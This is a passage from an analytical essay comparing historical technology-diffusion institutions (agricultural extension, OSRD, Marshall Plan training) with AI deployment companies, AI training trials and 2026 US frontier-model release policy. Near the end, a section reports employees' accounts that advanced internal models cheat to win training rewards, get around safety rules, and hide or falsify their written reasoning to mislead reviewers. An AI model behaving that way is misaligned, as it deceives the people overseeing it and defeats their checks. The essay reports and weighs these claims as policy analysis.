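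The Smith-Lever Act of 1914 made this approach national. The Act was meant to spread "useful and practical information on subjects relating to agriculture and home economics" and encourage people to apply it. The federal government gave each state $10,000 a year, plus a larger sum, based on its rural population, that the state had to match. The agricultural colleges ran the service, and counties usually contributed too. An agent lived in the county, visited farms, arranged demonstrations and answered questions at no charge. Other agents taught food preservation and household management, mostly to women. Agents could take farmers' problems they couldn't solve back to the college. OSRD's Office of Field Service later did something similar for soldiers using radar.

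The service did not reach everyone equally. In states with separate colleges for Black and white students, the legislature could decide which received the money, and southern legislatures gave it to the white colleges. Black agents also worked in the South, but they were far fewer than white agents and had less money.

Zvi Griliches's *Hybrid Corn* (1957) is the classic study of how farmers took up a new technology in these years. Hybrid corn yields more than ordinary corn, but farmers have to buy new seed every year. For each region, Griliches fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed:

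P(t) = K / (1 + e<sup>−(a + bt)</sup>)

Here P is the share at time t, K is the ceiling at which the share levels off, b is the speed of adoption, and a sets when adoption begins. A region takes about 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling if b is 1, and about 8.8 years if b is 0.5. Iowa was close to the faster speed and Alabama to the slower one.

Griliches attributed most of these differences to profit. Seed producers first developed varieties for the regions where they could sell the most, so farmers elsewhere had no suitable seed to buy. Once the seed arrived, farmers switched faster where it added more to their income. Farmers in a slow region could therefore be well informed and right to wait. The study gives reason to doubt that people who do not use a technology only need someone to explain it to them.

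In *Research Costs and Social Returns* (1958), Griliches estimated the public's gain from research on hybrid corn. The usually quoted figure is a return of about 700% a year, which he calculated by treating the benefits of past years as capital still earning interest and comparing the yearly total with the accumulated cost of the research. The more conventional measure, the interest rate at which costs and benefits balance, was between 35% and 40%. That is still very high, but he had chosen one of the great successes of agricultural research, and he did not separate the effect of the agents from the effect of the seed.

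In *Research Proximity and Productivity* (2019), Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley come closer to measuring the value of getting research to users, using county farm records from 1870 to 2000. The government placed the experiment stations at existing colleges, so nobody chose the sites for the promise of the farms nearby. After a station opened, land close to it became more productive than land farther away. This advantage grew for about 20 years, then shrank, and has largely disappeared today.

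Kantor and Whalley conclude that in the early decades distance kept many farmers from benefiting from publicly funded research. They credit extension agents, cars and telephones with removing this barrier, but all three spread at about the same time, so the study does not show how much the agents contributed.

### American machines and American management

Michela Giorcelli's *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (2019) has an unusually good comparison between giving firms equipment and training their managers. In the 1950s, as part of the Marshall Plan, the United States offered help to small and medium-sized Italian manufacturers. Some firms sent their managers on study trips to American companies, others received modern American machines on favourable terms, and some did both.

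The United States unexpectedly cut the programme's budget after firms had applied, so some applicants could not take part. Giorcelli compared the firms that took part with similar applicants excluded by the cut. Comparing only applicants helps separate the programme's effect from the firms' ambition, since ambitious firms are more likely to apply for any programme and might have grown faster than others even without it.

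Firms that sent managers to the United States for training were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and productivity rose for at least 15 years. Firms that received machines also improved, but the gains did not last. Firms that received both training and machines improved by more than the two separate effects combined, so the training made the machines more valuable.

The managers learned how to organise a factory, and that knowledge stays useful after any particular machine wears out. A short lesson in using a chatbot may lose its value as a machine does, since the chatbot will soon change. Italian firms in the 1950s were also far behind American ones and could copy practices that already worked. No country has long experience of organising work around AI, so nobody can yet offer a company a tour of proven practices.

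### Engineers inside the customer's company

AI companies have recently begun to offer on-site help themselves. Large organisations had struggled to turn general models into tools their staff could rely on. A report summarised in the University of Rochester's list of studies, *AI Use in the Workplace*, found that 60% of organisations had evaluated AI systems built for businesses, but only 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into production. The main obstacles were fragile workflows and systems that did not fit people's daily work.

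In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) set up the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it majority-owns, with more than $4 billion and 19 partners, mainly investment and consulting firms. To staff it, OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. In July the new company agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, which will bring the deployment company's staff of "forward deployed engineers" into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). These engineers work inside the customer's organisation. They first look for where AI could help most, then choose a few processes with the customer's managers and staff. For those processes, they build and test systems that connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data and software.

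Anthropic had announced a similar company a week earlier, with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) describes the intended customers as mid-sized businesses, such as community banks and regional health systems, that lack the staff to do this work alone. In its example, engineers work with the clinicians and IT staff of a group of medical practices to build tools for paperwork that takes up hours of the clinicians' day. Consulting firms such as Accenture and Deloitte already do this kind of work for Anthropic's largest customers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture*, sees the new company as a direct competitor to the big consulting firms.

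Working on site should help the AI companies learn what customers need, whereas Engelbart's laboratory was slow to learn what the network's users needed. But few customers will get this help. OpenAI has said that more than a million businesses use its products, so its first 150 specialists came to about one for every 6,700 businesses.

A county agent could tell a farmer to buy nothing, but a deployment engineer works for a company that earns more when customers use its model more. OpenAI's investment and consulting partners also have stakes in or sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. These may be among the first customers, in which case an investor could profit from both the help and the business that pays for it. The engineers still have a reason to give good advice, since a customer whose system fails will probably leave, but a small firm wondering whether it needs AI at all should ask someone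 else.

The government of Brazil's Federal District, which includes the capital, also teaches civil servants to use AI through its own school of government. According to *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026), they learn to load the relevant laws and documents into a custom assistant, which they can set up even with the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The course also has them switch off the settings that let companies train on their conversations, and it keeps them responsible for the result. Because the course does not depend on one company's product, it is closer to agricultural extension than the deployment companies are, although it teaches officials rather than the general public.

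The paper gives too little support for the claim in its title that lack of training is the main barrier. Its evidence is that productivity rose in two government offices after the course, which doesn't show how those offices would have done without it. Better evidence comes from trials that give everyone the same tool and vary the help.

### The same tool, with and without training

In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave 164 law students an exam that asked them to find the legal issues in a set of facts. They randomly assigned each student to work without AI, with optional access to a language model, or with the same optional access after about ten minutes of training.

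Access to the model without training did not improve students' results, and students with access alone wrote shorter answers than those with no AI. Training raised the share who used the model from 26% to 41%. Trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher than those with access alone, about a third of a letter grade. If training had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 3% of the time.

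Chen and Bao think the training worked mainly by getting more students to use the model, and only secondarily by making them better at it. A simple calculation shows what that would require. Take 100 students in each group:

1. Without training, 26 use the model. With training, 41 do, so training adds 15 users.
2. The trained group scores 0.27 points higher on average, or 27 points in total across the 100 students.
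3. If the whole gain came from the 15 new users, each of them gained 27 ÷ 15 = 1.8 points.

The estimated gain is roughly the difference between a C+ and an A, which is a lot to expect from a ten-minute lesson. It seems more likely that the training also helped the 26 students who would have used the model anyway, or that the true effect is smaller than 0.27. Chen and Bao stress that their estimates of the two effects are very uncertain. Even a third of this gain would justify the lesson.

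A trial in engineering education also supports this. According to the review *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Gan and colleagues had 95 undergraduates revise unfamiliar material on construction with lecture slides only, with an AI assistant, or with the assistant and a set method for writing prompts. All then took a test without AI. Students who had the assistant and the method scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those with slides only, enough to move an average student to about the 80th percentile. Those who had the assistant without the method scored about the same as the slides-only group. The effect is very large for such a small trial, so a repeat would probably find a smaller one.

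Some kinds of help fail, though. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Farach, Cambon and colleagues at Microsoft describe a one-day trial they ran with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In the first task, pairs wrote a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the business. Half of the pairs worked however they liked. The others had to meet by video, talk the plan through, and then ask Copilot to draft it from the transcript.

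Pairs given the procedure averaged 10.7 points out of 22, against 15.6 for pairs who worked freely. Of the 97 pairs in each group, 71 with the procedure handed in a plan, compared with 93 without it. Many of the 71 had trouble with the procedure. Among the pairs for which there was enough information, 37% never managed to meet. Farach and colleagues had also put the free groups in the morning and the procedure groups in the afternoon, when people may be more tired. An AI model did the grading and tended to give longer documents higher scores. Allowing for length cuts the gap by a third. Tiredness alone could not plausibly explain the rest, so the procedure probably did some harm.

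Farach and colleagues then compared two kinds of training. Some employees had an ordinary lesson on Copilot's features. Others learned to treat it as a "thought partner", going back and forth with it instead of asking one question as they would a search engine. Both groups were asked to write a response to concerns about AI. The thought-partner group's responses averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the other group's 17.3, a difference too small to rule out chance. Two-thirds of the responses earned full marks, so the exercise was too easy to separate the groups. The thought-partner group had a higher share of responses with full marks, 77% against 62%, but Farach and colleagues chose that measure after seeing the scores. Fewer than half of the thought-partner group handed in a response.

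The results of the Gap and law school trials are compatible, because everyone at Gap had some training and most of the law students had none. They suggest that a short introduction helps people who would otherwise ignore the tool or use it badly, while a fixed procedure can get in the way of people who already know their jobs.

The strongest result comes from a different kind of help, which Kim, Kim and Koning tested with 515 fast-growing startups in *Mapping AI into Production* (2026). All the firms received the same AI models, credits to pay for using them, and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. About half, chosen at random, also received case studies of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The rest attended workshops on running a business.

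The firms with case studies found 44% more uses for AI than the other firms, mainly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and had 1.9 times the revenue. They asked for 39.5% less outside investment and no more staff than the others. Kim and colleagues call the difficulty of knowing where to use AI the "mapping problem", which a firm may face even with good tools and skilled staff.

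The case studies worked much as Knapp's demonstration farm had, by letting people see what someone like them had already done. The revenue figure is harder to interpret, because the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms and most startups earn so little at first that a few successes can move the average a long way. One startup went from no revenue to $40,000, with four customers, during the ten-week programme. The firms were also ambitious new companies that had joined a startup programme and had few old habits to unlearn, so an established insurer or hospital would probably move more slowly.

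Help of any kind may also raise performance without teaching people much. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* also describes a trial with 69 young people aged 10 to 17 who were learning to program. Those with an AI coding tool did far better during ten practice sessions, but no better than the others on a test without it straight afterwards. That is acceptable for an office worker who will always have the tool, but it matters much more to a school, or to a company that needs staff who can tell when the AI is wrong.

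*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a trial of 1,174 adults in which an AI assistant narrowed the gap between more and less educated people on a workplace task. Everyone then answered questions about the task without the assistant, including one in which they had to explain the cause of the problem to a boss who had not yet read their email. The group with the assistant also had a tutorial on using it, so the result reflects the combined effect of access and instruction.

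### What users report and what trials measure

Few workers have employers that offer AI training. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog Liberty Street Economics, draws on a national survey from November 2025, in which 39% of employed Americans had used AI tools at work in the previous year. Use ranged from 16% of those earning under $50,000 to 66% of those earning over $200,000. About 38% said training was important to them, but only 16% had an employer that offered any. Workers without a college degree were among those who valued training most, but they were less likely to have it.

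The workers without training said they would give up an average of 11.4% of their salary for an otherwise identical job that offered extensive AI training. But 61% would give up nothing, so the average comes from a minority who strongly want it. A public service like agricultural extension would have to find the workers who want training, including some who earn too little to give up any pay.

Employers show a similar pattern. In August 2026 the New York Fed surveyed businesses in New York and northern New Jersey, and Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) gives the results:

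| Regional businesses, August 2026 | Service firms | Manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI in the past six months | 61% | 51% |
| Same question in 2025 | 40% | 26% |
| Median share of workers using it, among firms that use AI | 17% | 7% |
| Retrained workers because of AI, among firms that use AI | Just over a third | More than 20% |

In a typical service firm with 100 employees that says it uses AI, about 17 people use it. About half of the firms without AI said their work did not lend itself to it, and about a third lacked staff with the skills. Cost was among the least common reasons. The survey doesn't show whether the firms that cite their kind of work are like Griliches's farmers, for whom the right seed did not yet exist, or have not looked hard enough, as Kim and colleagues would suggest.

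Among workers who had used AI tools in the past year, 66% said the tools made them more productive, though 19% said their tasks took longer because they were still learning. Only 39% of workers had used the tools, so about a quarter of all workers reported a gain. People who found that AI did not work for them may also have stopped using it and so not been counted.

People are also poor judges of their own speed. In 2025 the research group METR had 16 experienced software developers do 246 real tasks, with AI allowed on a random half. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Those tools are now well out of date, and developers today may well be faster with AI, but the finding about self-assessment is harder to dismiss. Similarly, pairs in the Gap trial who followed the procedure wrote much weaker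 plans but rated the experience about the same as everyone else did.

Trials err in the other direction, overstating the gains from AI, when they give people help that ordinary workers lack. This may be one reason many trials find gains that have yet to show up clearly in national productivity figures. The newsletter writer aleximas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, thinks this is probably the usual delay with new technology, since computers were widespread by 1987 but had not yet shown up in those figures either. Firms may also need years to reorganise. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that manufacturers adopting industrial AI became less productive and profitable at first and gained later. Its data come from 2017 and 2021 and cover factory systems, not chatbots, but the early drop and later gain match the curve Engelbart drew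 for people learning a powerful new tool. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, trace the gains they find to knowledge that firms build up by using AI, which a new customer can't buy along with the model.

A much larger trial of training began in May 2026. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro et al., 2026) describes a plan to randomly assign about 10,000 employees of one of Europe's largest banks to four groups: one would get short training sessions, another emails encouraging them to use AI and sharing examples, another both, and the last neither. The research team includes staff of OpenAI and of the bank BBVA, a founding partner of the OpenAI Deployment Company. The main measure is the number of messages each employee sends to OpenAI's tools, which will show whether training gets reluctant people to use AI, but not whether it improves their work.

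## Whether the precedents apply to today's AI institutions

After the war Bush wrote that OSRD was "a richly suggestive guide for other undertakings", although he had warned the president in 1945 about carrying its methods into peacetime. Gross and Sampat find it unclear which undertakings he meant. Others have since cited wartime research as a model for work on space travel, cancer, clean energy and vaccines, and some now look to Bush, Licklider and their successors for guidance on AI.

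That advice depends on four premises:

1. The institutions these men built caused computing to spread.
2. The record shows which features of the institutions mattered, above all leaders who understood the technology.
3. The conditions that made those features work still hold.
4. People are better off when more of them get a new technology sooner.

### Who draws the analogy and who rejects it

In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White argue for learning from precedent. They describe five occasions when people built new institutions to cope with an upheaval, including America's Progressive Era reforms, the ARPANET and Taiwan's online public consultations. They want similar investment for AI, in areas such as proof of identity, the courts and retraining, and complain that only a tiny fraction of AI money goes to preparing society for AI. All three have ties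 to the industry. Weyl and White work at Microsoft, and Evans is a researcher at Google and a professor at the University of Chicago.

Taylor started the ARPANET project. Licklider had imagined such a network but put it off, so the essay is wrong to say he led the project. The universities joined partly because the office that paid for their computers pressed them to. Anyone who followed the essay's account would copy the vision and the cooperation but miss the financial pressure.

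Gross and Sampat cite three scholars of innovation, David Mowery, Richard Nelson and Ben Martin, who argued in 2010 that the Manhattan Project is a poor model for climate research. The project had one goal and one customer, the government, while clean energy has to suit countless customers who already own equipment that works. The same is true of AI in offices, schools and homes. Gross and Sampat largely agree, but reply that OSRD as a whole is a better guide than the Manhattan Project because it ran dozens of projects for many military users.

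An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University instead compares AI with markets and bureaucracies, which also condense enormous amounts of information so that strangers can deal with one another. On this view, Licklider's management style matters less than which groups gain power when a new system for handling information is introduced alongside older ones.

### Did these institutions cause computing to spread?

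Military and space programmes also did much to advance computing, for their own reasons. The military's air-defence network gave Licklider his first experience of interactive screens and later some spare computers, and the Minuteman missile and the Apollo spacecraft used most of the early integrated circuits. Those orders did not depend on who ran ARPA's computing office.

Chips also became much cheaper. In 1968 Licklider and Taylor estimated that an hour's share of a processor cost $5 and expected the price to fall by at least half every two years. At that rate, the hour would have cost about two cents in 1984, when Apple launched the Macintosh. Sharing a processor saves little money at that price, and somebody would almost certainly have sold small computers to households. Companies such as Apple and IBM then paid for most of the factories, marketing and software.

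These causes overlap, so nobody can separate out what the institutions contributed. For example, many of the people who designed the commercial products had trained on government contracts. Gross and Sampat's comparison of counties is the best statistical evidence on any of the three men's institutions, but it counts patents, not users.

There is a stronger case that the institutions shaped how computing spread than that they made it spread. Weyl and colleagues point to the Request for Comments process, which began informally in 1969 and in which people at different organisations worked out the network's technical standards in the open. Xerox, by contrast, kept the Star closed to other companies' programs. If companies alone had built the first large networks, they might well have built several that did not connect. This is speculation, but it fits how companies behaved at the time.

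This weaker claim is still useful for AI. Chatbots reached a billion people without the help of a public institution, so one modelled on ARPA would add little to their spread. It might affect whether different companies' AI systems can work together. Weyl and colleagues want shared standards for this because AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, may otherwise cooperate only with agents from the same company.

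### Which features mattered

Histories of research mostly cover places that succeeded, which can make a common feature look like a cause of success. Suppose that 100 research offices existed in the 1960s and 90 had technically literate heads. Suppose also that literacy made no difference, so a tenth of the offices with literate heads and a tenth of those without became famous. Nine of the ten famous offices would then have had literate heads, and a historian who studied only those ten might conclude that literacy made them successful. To find out otherwise, the historian would need to know about the 90 offices that did not become famous.

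All five of Weyl and colleagues' main precedents are successes, though they also call India's digital identity and payment system a cautionary tale. They do acknowledge that history is full of promising visions that failed, and mention the "smart cities" of the 2010s, when coalitions of officials, planners and technologists tried to run cities better with digital systems and mostly struggled.

One partial remedy is to compare projects that went well and badly under the same people. OSRD's medical committee succeeded with natural penicillin and failed with the synthetic kind. Its malaria programme tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people, and produced chloroquine, which became very important after the war but came too late for the troops. They took atabrine, which was already on sale before the war. Robert Kahn led DARPA's computing office very ably, but its self-driving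 vehicle disappointed everyone. Since the same leaders got different results, the difficulty of the problem and the presence of a willing user must also have mattered.

OSRD also organized research in nearly opposite ways. It concentrated radar work in one laboratory because the parts of a radar set had to work together, and it spread malaria research across many companies and universities because each could test compounds separately. Its experience therefore doesn't support a general rule of either concentrating talent or spreading money.

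Bush had other advantages besides technical knowledge. Gross and Sampat mention his trusted access to the president, his experience running other research bodies, an effectively unrestricted budget, and a new agency with little red tape. An equally knowledgeable official without these advantages would probably achieve much less.

Leaders who understand technology also make technical mistakes. Bush designed the memex around microfilm, which was a sensible choice in 1945, but it took a digital computer to make anything like it practical. He ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rocketry because he saw such rockets as weapons for a later war, but Germany was firing long-range V-2 rockets at London by September 1944. The V-2s did not change the outcome of the war, so his ranking holds up better than his forecast. He did not neglect rockets in general, and from 1943 OSRD's rocket division authorised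 $85 million in contracts, second only to radar.

Licklider made Engelbart's group rely on a distant shared computer, and Engelbart saw no need for mail between computers, though each man knew his subject as well as almost anyone alive.

A defender of literate leadership would probably be right to reply that an official who doesn't understand the field will make such mistakes more often and notice them later. But in these cases, a second option usually limited the damage. OSRD paid for several ways of making bomb material at once, and Taylor's NASA grant freed Engelbart from the equipment Licklider had chosen. These cases are better evidence for having several knowledgeable funders than for finding one outstanding one.

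### Whether the conditions still hold

The sums of money are now far larger. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives the companies' plans for 2026, which cover data centres, chips and other infrastructure:

| | Spending | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OSRD | More than $9 billion in 2022 prices | 1940–46 |
| Amazon | $220 billion | 2026 |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | 2026 |
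| Microsoft | About $170 billion | 2026 |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | 2026 |

The four companies could spend about $740 billion in one year, roughly 70 times what OSRD spent in total, after allowing for inflation since 2022. The ratio is only a rough guide because OSRD mostly paid for research, while the companies' spending is on buildings and equipment. The economy has also grown, but the companies' plans still come to more than 2% of American output, while the $167.5 million OSRD spent in its largest year was less than a tenth of one percent.

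The old funders had influence partly because they paid for so much of the work. When Taylor wanted Lawrence Roberts to run the ARPANET, he had ARPA's director remind Lincoln Laboratory how much of its money came from the agency. No public body has that influence over the frontier AI companies. The $5 billion the White House pledged for AI in science is less than 1% of what the four companies may spend this year.

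The companies also depend on their investors in a way that Bush's contractors, who worked at "no profit, no loss", did not. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, to the four and finds that all five except Microsoft spent more on capital projects in the third quarter than their operations brought in. On October 30, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of worries about this spending. A company that depends on investors this way has a strong reason to start selling a new model soon.

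OSRD could also call on most of the country's leading physicists. No agency could easily recruit their equivalents in AI now, because companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on equipment can outbid a university or a ministry for the few people who know how to build the largest models. But an agency now has many more capable institutions to choose from. Gross and Sampat compare the hundreds of companies and dozens of universities that OSRD could consider with the thousands of companies and nearly 300 research universities in the United States today.

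The pace is also faster now. More than 30 years passed between Licklider's arrival at ARPA and the closing of the public internet backbone, which gave people time to write standards and train users. Applicants for NAIRR computing time may wait three months for an answer, and by then the model they wanted to study may have a successor. Weyl and colleagues write that AI's abilities are advancing far faster than the institutions meant to govern them.

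Public research can move quickly, however, as OSRD's quick reviews and short contracts showed. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) defines a crisis problem as urgent, high-stakes and often unanticipated. In their later paper, Gross and Sampat describe how the National Institutes of Health struggled to turn to Covid-19, partly because it was used to funding researchers' own proposals through peer review, while private donors gave out "fast grants". They suggest that agencies could keep emergency contracts ready, or the government could set up a special agency to activate in a crisis.

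Teaching shopkeepers to use a chatbot does not fit that definition, but learning to control the strongest AI models may. OSRD's practice of backing several methods at once would suit that work well. A public body would not have to match the companies' budgets, because it would mostly pay for people, tests and a modest amount of computing.

### Whether faster release is better

Most of the technology in the earlier cases, such as penicillin, was plainly worth spreading. But Bush did not want everyone to have everything his agency, OSRD, paid for. OSRD started the research that led to the atomic bomb. Once a bomb looked possible, the agency changed its contracts so that the government would control the patents, and handed the work to the Army.

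The same question has come up at the leading AI companies. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates describe models that are far more powerful than the public versions and hard, if not impossible, to control in tests. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

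The sources gave Mills two technical reasons. First, companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at winning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety rules. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version to satisfy the people checking.

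The sources are anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many employees "many" means. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Still, some company leaders have said similar things in public. In September Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development.

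An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company denied the problem. Anthropic's point about internal models is strong because, according to Mills, unreleased models have caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download.

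The US government has also begun to intervene, but has not settled who decides. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before companies release their most advanced models. The order did not let the government approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

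On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Weyl and colleagues describe an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. Within hours, the company switched the models off for every customer. It restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

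The administration finished the details of the voluntary review in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A month later it had not published them, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October Conner was still asking which models the rules cover and who has seen them.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that keeping the framework secret helps the large companies, which have read the rules, while the government largely left open-source developers out of its preview. The White House planned to exempt many of those developers, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), but developers who cannot read the rules cannot be sure they qualify. By contrast, the companies that refused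 OSRD's first patent clause could read it and negotiate another.

A public, binding rule made through the normal process would meet the legal critics' objections to the June order, though the critics seem to disagree with each other. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order rests on broad presidential discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order lays out a workable system but regrets that it is not mandatory.

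The administration moved the other way on September 29, when it announced an agreement with industry and an order on "super intelligence". The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms for the companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Truman vetoed a science bill in 1947 because it left public decisions to private citizens, and he would probably have objected to this agreement for the same reason.

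Wider use of today's models also carries less visible risks. According to the Knight essay, developers train these models to do well on average, which makes them do worse in unusual situations, and the models may give no sign that a situation is unusual. A chatbot that gives good advice on most benefit claims may give bad advice on an unusual one. Such harm is also hard to report. The essay compares it to grain grading in the nineteenth century, when farmers in the American Midwest knew the system hurt them but struggled to say how.

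The best defence of wider use is that it does not require companies to release their strongest models. In the trials of AI at work, people often gained from being shown how to use a tool they already had. A teacher can plan lessons with a reliable chatbot that cannot prove theorems. The public can also benefit from a powerful model it cannot use. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and anyone can now use the result.

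This defence has limits. If the strongest models stay inside a few companies, those companies gain an advantage that nobody else can check, and their staff still face the risks of using the models. Holding back also gains only as much time as competitors need to release something similar. But the defence does separate two decisions that people often treat as one: whether to help more people use AI and whether to release the next model.

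### What each kind of body can still use

For a funder, the best-supported lesson is to hire people who understand the field, let them choose a goal, and make sure that researchers they turn down can apply elsewhere. The Pentagon gave Licklider a ready buyer, which most newer agencies lack. As a substitute, Weyl and colleagues suggest the advance market commitment, a funder's promise to buy a product if someone develops it. A funder could use one to get a reading tutor for schools that companies consider unprofitable. It could also pay several teams to try different ways of controlling advanced models. A public funder can no longer expect to steer the whole field by paying for most of it.

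A company can learn more from Engelbart's failure than from his inventions. The information centre's users needed a stable system, but the researchers kept changing it. A company should therefore keep a stable version for people who depend on it and put someone other than the researchers in charge of that version. It should also check a new model before its own staff use it widely. The worst likely result of trying a new version of NLS was that Engelbart's programmers would lose a day's work, whereas an AI company's strongest model may deceive the company's own staff first and harm outsiders before the company has released anything.

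For a public agency, the farm and field services are the most useful precedents, because their staff had nothing to sell and could take users' problems back to the researchers. An agency could also use quick contracts, as OSRD did, and recruit experts on secondment. Weyl and colleagues note that an American law has for decades let the government and research institutions exchange staff, and that Britain's AI Security Institute does something similar.

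An agency cannot learn from these precedents when to stop a release. Bush, Licklider and Engelbart were trying to get technology out of the laboratory. The one large exception, the atomic bomb, had a single customer that also controlled the patents, whereas AI companies own their models and sell them to the public. An agency that has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release would learn more from the regulators of medicines and aircraft.
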